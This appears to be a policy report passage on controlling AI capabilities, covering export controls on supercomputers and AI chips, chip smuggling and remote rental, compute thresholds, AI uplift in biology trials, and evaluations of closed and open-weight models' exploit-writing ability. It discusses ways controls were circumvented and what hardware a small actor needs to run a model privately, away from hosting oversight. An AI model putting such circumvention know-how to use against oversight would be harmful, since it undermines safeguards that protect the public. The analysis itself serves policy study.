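Federal figures cover all privately made guns without serial numbers, printed or not. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives counted 1,629 suspected recoveries in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Most came from kits of nearly finished parts, and the bureau's totals don't show how many were printed. Its count of recovered devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically also rose, from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. Some of these devices were printed and others were imported metal parts. A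 2022 rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, subjects many of the kits to ordinary gun law. That may push some buyers towards printing.

### What the holder of a file still needs

In economics, complements are goods that are useful only together. The complements of a nuclear design are weapons material, an industrial workforce and tacit knowledge, and acquiring any of them can take a state years. A printed-gun design needs a cheap printer, common plastic, some purchased parts and a few evenings of practice. It also needs ammunition, which is easy to buy in most of the United States but much harder to get in Britain or Japan, so the same file is more dangerous in some countries than in others.

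A leaked design helps more when everything else needed to build the weapon is easy to get. Suppose a state needs ten years to produce weapons material and three years to design a bomb, and can do both at once. A stolen design saves it no time, because producing the material still takes ten years. Now suppose a hobbyist would need a year to design a working gun but could get a printer and materials within a week. With a leaked file, the hobbyist could start building the gun in about a week instead of a year.

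One difficulty in controlling information is that a file that seems harmless at release may become dangerous later, even if nobody changes it. The Liberator's files were as easy to download in 2014 as in 2024, but by 2024 printers were cheaper and other hobbyists had improved the designs. Model weights require fewer hard-to-get additions than either kind of weapon design, since anyone can rent the hardware to run them. But a user who wants to do something physical with a model's advice still has to obtain the materials, equipment and practical skill.

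### Novices in the laboratory

AI might supply some of that skill. A model can answer questions at any hour and suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed attempt, much as an experienced colleague would. Researchers have tested this mostly in biology, where the worry is that a model could help a novice do work that used to require training.

AI helps a lot with written tasks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% when they also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model, though the groups were small. In a 2026 trial by the model-testing company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, the novices with AI also beat experts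 who had only the internet.

Physical work has given a different result so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial, held in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. It had 153 participants, nearly all with very little laboratory experience, while earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that detect dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless substitute. They had safety training but no instructions or teacher.

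Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The AI users did get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI helped most with growing cells. 69% of AI users succeeded at this, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI users finished it about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But so few participants completed the tasks that the main comparison is weak. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

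Tacit knowledge seems to explain part of the gap between written and physical work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. The novices also could not always tell when a model was wrong, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. People usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, so the researchers had expected it to be difficult. But more than half of the people with only the internet learned to do it, perhaps because online video had lowered this barrier before AI did.

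The trial made some things easier than they would be for a small actor. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory that stocked the right supplies, and they did not have to buy materials, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. Other conditions made the work harder. The models they used are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had about five years.

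## Supercomputers and AI chips

Model weights are useless without a computer to run them, just as a weapon design is useless without materials and equipment. Governments tried to restrict fast computers long before large AI models existed, and since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips used for most of the world's AI work. These controls mainly affect developers, because running a published model takes far less hardware than training it.

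### Limits on supercomputers

In the early 1990s the United States began to rate computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An official could calculate the rating from a machine's specifications, mainly the speed and number of its processors, without running a program on it. The government at first defined a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more, and raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994.

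In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced that it would sort countries into four tiers for computer exports. Japan and most of western Europe could buy freely, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. Most of the arguments were about the third tier, some 50 countries that included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. Buyers there needed a licence only for computers above a performance limit, which the government kept raising.

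| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary processors were improving almost as fast. Congress had also required exporters to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. By 1999 the rules covered a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, and Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified it as a weapon.

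Buyers could also combine cheap machines. In 1994 two NASA researchers linked 16 ordinary PC processors with standard network cables into a cluster they called Beowulf, and other laboratories soon copied the idea. A licence rule that applied to each machine separately could not stop anyone from buying a hundred machines below the limit.

The 1995 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. *Building on the Basics* argued that a threshold makes sense only if it lies above the performance of machines that nobody can control and below the performance that important military work requires. A machine's controllability depended on its size, its price, how many had been sold and how much the buyer needed the maker's help after the sale. The study judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable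 and that this level would rise to about 7,000 MTOPS by 1997.

In 1998 Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that the study gave little evidence that such machines were uncontrollable. The GAO also found that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although the government had asked for this. But in December 2000 the GAO itself called the control system ineffective, because a country could link many uncontrolled computers to get the performance of a controlled one. It recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it would need once other countries had this computing power.

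Both were probably right about different machines. Clusters worked well on problems that split into independent parts and badly on problems that required processors to exchange data constantly, so a large single machine was still worth having. Russian nuclear weapons laboratories worked to get American ones, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine for supplying one of the laboratories. The limits may have slowed some military calculations, but nobody measured by how much. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a measure better suited to scientific computing.

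### Controls on AI chips since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule again used a theoretical rating, the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip did 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. To need a licence, a chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

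Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were close to the controlled chips but had slower connections. Chinese firms could buy them legally for about a year, until October 2023, when the department restricted them too by dropping the test of connection speed. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, whose weights it published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

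American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Framework, which also covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. It also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rules, in April, but allowed them again that summer.

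On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. The rule capped sales to China at half the number sold in the United States and required testing by an independent laboratory. Newer and faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, stayed under the presumption of denial. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and did not know whether the Chinese government would let the chips in. That government wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

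### Smuggled and rented chips

AI chips are small and valuable, so they are much easier to smuggle than machine tools. A chip worth around $30,000 fits in a suitcase, although most travel in servers. Little is known about how many are smuggled, but in 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. On the same day as the H200 announcement, American prosecutors revealed a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

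Chinese companies can also use controlled chips without importing them. American rules treat renting a computer as a service, not an export, so a Chinese firm could generally rent chips in a third country. The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives of training data and trained models on about 300 rented servers in a data centre there. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under the export rules.

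China still has much less computing power than the United States. A 2025 study of large AI clusters by Pilz and other researchers estimated that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%, though it covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Controls on chipmaking equipment probably explain much of this gap, because they limit how many good chips Huawei and others can make.

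### Checking where a chip is

Several researchers and members of Congress have proposed making it possible to verify where AI chips are. In the version described by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne in 2024, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

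This would show whether a chip was in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which side of a nearby border it was on. Relocation sensors in machine tools stop a moved machine from working, but this method would not stop a chip from working unless the maker added a lock. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the technological readiness of location tracking in hardware as low, and that of two older methods, tracking shipments through distributors and inspecting data centres, as high. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

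Buyers may object to location checks. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied having installed. Foreign customers had similar suspicions about American encryption products in the 1990s. Location checks would also do nothing about rented chips, because those chips are where their owners report them to be.

### What it takes to run a large open model

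Kimi K3 is a good test of how much hardware a user needs. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the model's weights on 27 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights).

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of the model's weights in fast memory. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and according to NVIDIA they are in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, so they need 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes twelve chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and H200 servers usually contain eight chips each, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or sixteen chips.

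Rental prices vary with the contract, but $3.50 an hour per H200 is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, sixteen chips cost $56 an hour, or about $450 for an eight-hour day and $41,000 for a month. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost $224 an hour. Northflank, a cloud company, points out that this recommendation is for a busy service and is not a minimum. A criminal group could afford the smaller setup, and many individuals could afford it for a day.

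Most users have no reason to rent chips, because they can pay a company to run the model for them. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on release day, most at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. Renting sixteen chips for a day costs $450, which would buy 30 million tokens of output. A small actor would pay for private hardware mainly to keep the hosting company from seeing its requests.

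Large models can also run without data-centre chips. In July 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a developer's report that Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters, ran at a usable speed on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. By the same arithmetic, K3 would fit on four, but it would run slowly. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. These take up 52 gigabytes, which the computer has to read from memory for every token. The desktops read about 800 gigabytes a second, so four of them, working in turn, could write at most about 15 tokens a second for one user. That is faster than most people read, but far too slow to run hundreds of automated attacks at once.

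Running K3 takes little computation compared with training a model of its class. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 needs about 2 × 10^17 operations for a million tokens. Regulators often use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a very large training run. With that much computation, K3 could generate about 500 trillion tokens.

### Models that fit on a laptop

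A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. It is much less capable than K3, which has 93 times as many parameters, but small models keep improving. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one particular score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

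Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the hardware required for several kinds of harm, such as disinformation campaigns, targeted phishing and voice-cloning fraud. He based each estimate on a real case, broke the case down into pieces of text, image and sound, and measured the computation needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. One V100 or one Apple desktop was powerful enough for most of the cases. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper estimate for all of them.

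The result shows that such campaigns need little hardware, but it doesn't show that small models would carry them out well. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, and developers may have tuned their models to do well on tests. The scores also come from a leaderboard of older models, the best of which reached only 52%. A mediocre model is probably more useful for fraud and propaganda than for other harms, since a fraudster can send thousands of messages and needs only a few replies. The gap between a laptop model and K3 matters much more for finding new flaws in well-defended software, which is a harder task.

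If regulators lowered the limits far enough to cover this hardware, they would stop businesses and laboratories before they stopped the harmful campaigns. Puri measured the computing needed for ordinary jobs such as predicting the shapes of proteins, transcribing calls and training systems that recommend products. Each job needed more computing than any of the campaigns.

### Why training thresholds decay

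Several laws and proposals single out AI models by the amount of compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, and recommends updating them and adding other measures.

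The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score, C, and assumed that it rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k measures what extra compute contributes, and b measures the quality of the training methods and data. Comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families separates the two. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in their scores give k, which averages 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods and data therefore cut the compute needed for a fixed score by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

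At that rate a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. It would then be well below both thresholds. An H200 does about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so the number of chips falls like this:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H200s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
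| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |

At $3.50 per chip-hour, the sixfold gain cuts the rental bill from about $245 million to under $7 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would bring the bill down to around $4 million. Most small actors can't afford $7 million, but a start-up or a university consortium can, so more organizations could supply an open model. A cluster of 900 chips is also much easier to hide from an inspector than one of 32,000.

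The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family they used, Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year, and they distrust the highest results. The sixfold figure may also be too high for small developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 in tiny training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. These tests covered only the first stage of training and some fairly easy questions, so the two estimates are hard to compare.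 Still, they suggest that someone training a model on a few chips gains more slowly than a large company does.

Thresholds also have the opposite problem of covering more models every year as leading developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep the number manageable will miss more of the capable models below it. Kembery objects that supporters of thresholds want to adjust them over time but have not said what evidence or procedure they would use.

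### The leaders' own training runs

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of this in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The threshold that governments had set to identify the world's best models therefore missed some of them.

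Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also concluded that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

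*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the largest, such as Claude Fable, and guessed that Fable took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If newer methods cut that by a factor of three, a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it. These figures are guesses, but Nesov's main point holds. A control depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take, which Anthropic did not disclose.

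Small developers stay behind the leaders even as training gets cheaper because, as Pilz and colleagues pointed out, the same improvements help the leaders too. With a sixfold gain each year, a developer that can afford a hundredth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 31 months (6^2.6 ≈ 100). By then the leader will have had the same gains and probably bought more chips too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about five times a year.

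A training threshold or a chip control can therefore keep a small developer behind the frontier indefinitely, but it can delay that developer from reaching any particular capability by a few years at most. The leading developer can eliminate the 31-month delay by publishing its model's weights.

### Chip shortages and open release

If a shortage of chips made Chinese developers more willing to publish their weights, the American controls may have helped small actors get good models.

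One argument for publishing a model's weights is that a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can let other companies serve them. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights gives access to computing capacity that other people have paid for (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The K3 licence fits this explanation. According to Willison, a hosting business whose group has revenue above $20 million a year must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot can earn money from chips it could not have bought.

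But companies have good reasons to publish weights even when they aren't short of chips. Meta helped make the practice popular in 2023 and had more chips than almost anyone. Publishing weights brings a young company users and a reputation, and makes it harder for its competitors to charge high prices. The Chinese government also favours openness, and Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chan thinks limited compute makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

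It would help to know whether Chinese developers with more chips publish fewer of their models. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed while publishing many smaller ones. That fits the theory that the chip shortage encourages publishing, but it could equally be ordinary commercial caution. The shortage probably gave most of these companies another reason to publish models they would have published anyway.

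### Suppliers and users

Chip controls reduce how many strong open models Chinese developers can train, and probably delay the best of them. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The delay is hard to estimate because every developer has some chips. A single run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H200s for 90 days, and the middle estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 was more than four times that number. The smuggled chips were of various types and went to many buyers, so no one company could have used them all. Still, the controls can't prevent a large company from completing one big run, though they leave it with fewer chips for experiments, second attempts and paying customers.

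The controls change very little for users of a published model. Sixteen chips are too few to show up in any estimate of smuggling, and most users can rent them legally or pay a hosting company by the token. Hardware still limits the scale of what they can do. A group with one rented cluster can run only a limited number of copies of K3 at once, and has to pay for more hardware to attack more targets. The cloud and hosting companies that supply this hardware could refuse to serve the group if they knew what it was doing.

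Someone running a small model on a laptop doesn't need a supercomputer or AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists restricting the sale of personal computers and gaming chips as a possible measure, but rates its readiness as low. Even under a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, the paper would ideally exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work has come to need very little compute.

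## Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight models that followed it

Chip controls restrict developers but barely affect the users of a published model. In April 2026 Anthropic took a different approach by restricting access to its own hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement to 7 April. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale and instead gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Less than five months later the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored about as well on some of the same tests. This is the clearest test so far of holding back an AI model, because several institutes measured the restricted model or the ones that followed it,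 often on the same tasks.

### What Anthropic held back

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers didn't intend. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker runs their own commands on the target. Earlier Claude models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6, its leading model from February 2026, to write exploits for flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

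Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench to test this skill. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. A scoring program runs the model's code and checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code an attacker chooses.

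Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting two versions of the test together. According to Anthropic, no other model did so on any flaw in those two versions. One other model did so on two flaws using a proprietary scaffold, which is software built around a model to plan its work and run its tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit development.

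### From April to August

OpenAI soon reached this level of ability too. Its GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but Mythos Preview cost far more to run.

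Anthropic also kept improving the restricted model. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it was also the first model to complete a harder simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. By June Anthropic had two newer models, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, and OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

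On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The department lifted the order on 1 July.

Three strong open-weight models came out between June and August. Accounts of their release dates differ, mostly because the developers announced the models before publishing the weights. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* dates Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 to one day after the order, which would be 13 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), dates the open-weight release to 16 June. Both are right if Z.ai offered the model through its own service first. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good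 at hacking* (2026), it held the weights back for two weeks, so they came out around 28 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 1 July | Commerce Department lifts its order | 85 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 111 |
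| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |

For somebody who wants to run a model in private, the date of the weights is the one that counts.

### How to measure the lag

Testers measure the open-closed lag by giving the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of older closed models. They then find the closed model with the nearest score and count the months between the two models' release dates.

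Models rarely take exactly the same set of tests, so CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. It gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score on one scale, chosen to fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

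A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one. CAISI can then plot the ability of the best closed models over time and see when they passed the score of a new open-weight model.

A lag in months is easy to understand but becomes unstable when the closed frontier jumps, as it did in April. If an open-weight model released on 28 August scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, its lag would be counted from 7 April and would be less than five months. If it scored slightly lower, the latest closed model it had matched might be from February, and the lag would be more than six months. A difference of a point or two on a test can therefore move the estimate by two months. Drawing a smooth trend line through the closed models avoids this sudden step, but the estimate then depends on how the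 line is drawn.

### The lag before GLM-5.3

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the level of an expert with ten or more years of experience, so these tests give limited information about the hardest work.

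AISI's other test was the simulated company network, called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers, and a model has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier even seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It concluded from both kinds of test that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

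CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it rented. It judged that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cyber ability, where it was similar to Opus 4.6, and by six months overall, where it was similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It had put V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
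|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI's general index, which combines tests from many subjects, put the average lag at only about three months in late 2025. Some of the difference is due to the choice of tests. Public benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of open-weight models. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% in CAISI's tests and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. GLM-5.2's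 developers could not have trained on PortBench, even by accident, because CAISI has never published it.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on exploits. News coverage in June made the gap look smaller than the institutes found it to be. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to both models in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools.

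Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and four publicly released closed models had already completed them. On ExploitBench, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. So in July, the open-weight models the two institutes had tested still lacked the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

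### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 had that ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported Anthropic's own comparison of the two models. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference well within chance. If the attempts were independent, the result is compatible with Mythos Preview being anywhere from three percentage points worse to six points better. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

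Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and evidence that a cheap open-weight rival is dangerous could help get that rival restricted. The evidence also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI is in the same position. Its president publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. But Anthropic gains nothing commercially from reporting that a competitor had nearly matched a model Anthropic once considered too dangerous to sell. Testers with no product to sell also obtained similar results.

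CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. With the scores converted to percentages, the results can be put side by side:

| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
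| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% | |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | | |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | | |
| GLM-5.3 | 61% | 52% | 54% |
| Mythos 5 | | | 78% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. In CAISI's joint report with AISI on K3, GLM-5.2 scored 24% instead of 21%, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, GLM-5.3's score is clearly much closer to Mythos Preview's than to that of GLM-5.2, which is only about ten weeks older. Much of the jump came from training aimed at cyber tasks.

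Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed frontier model Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was still months behind at building exploits. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in a six-hour test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

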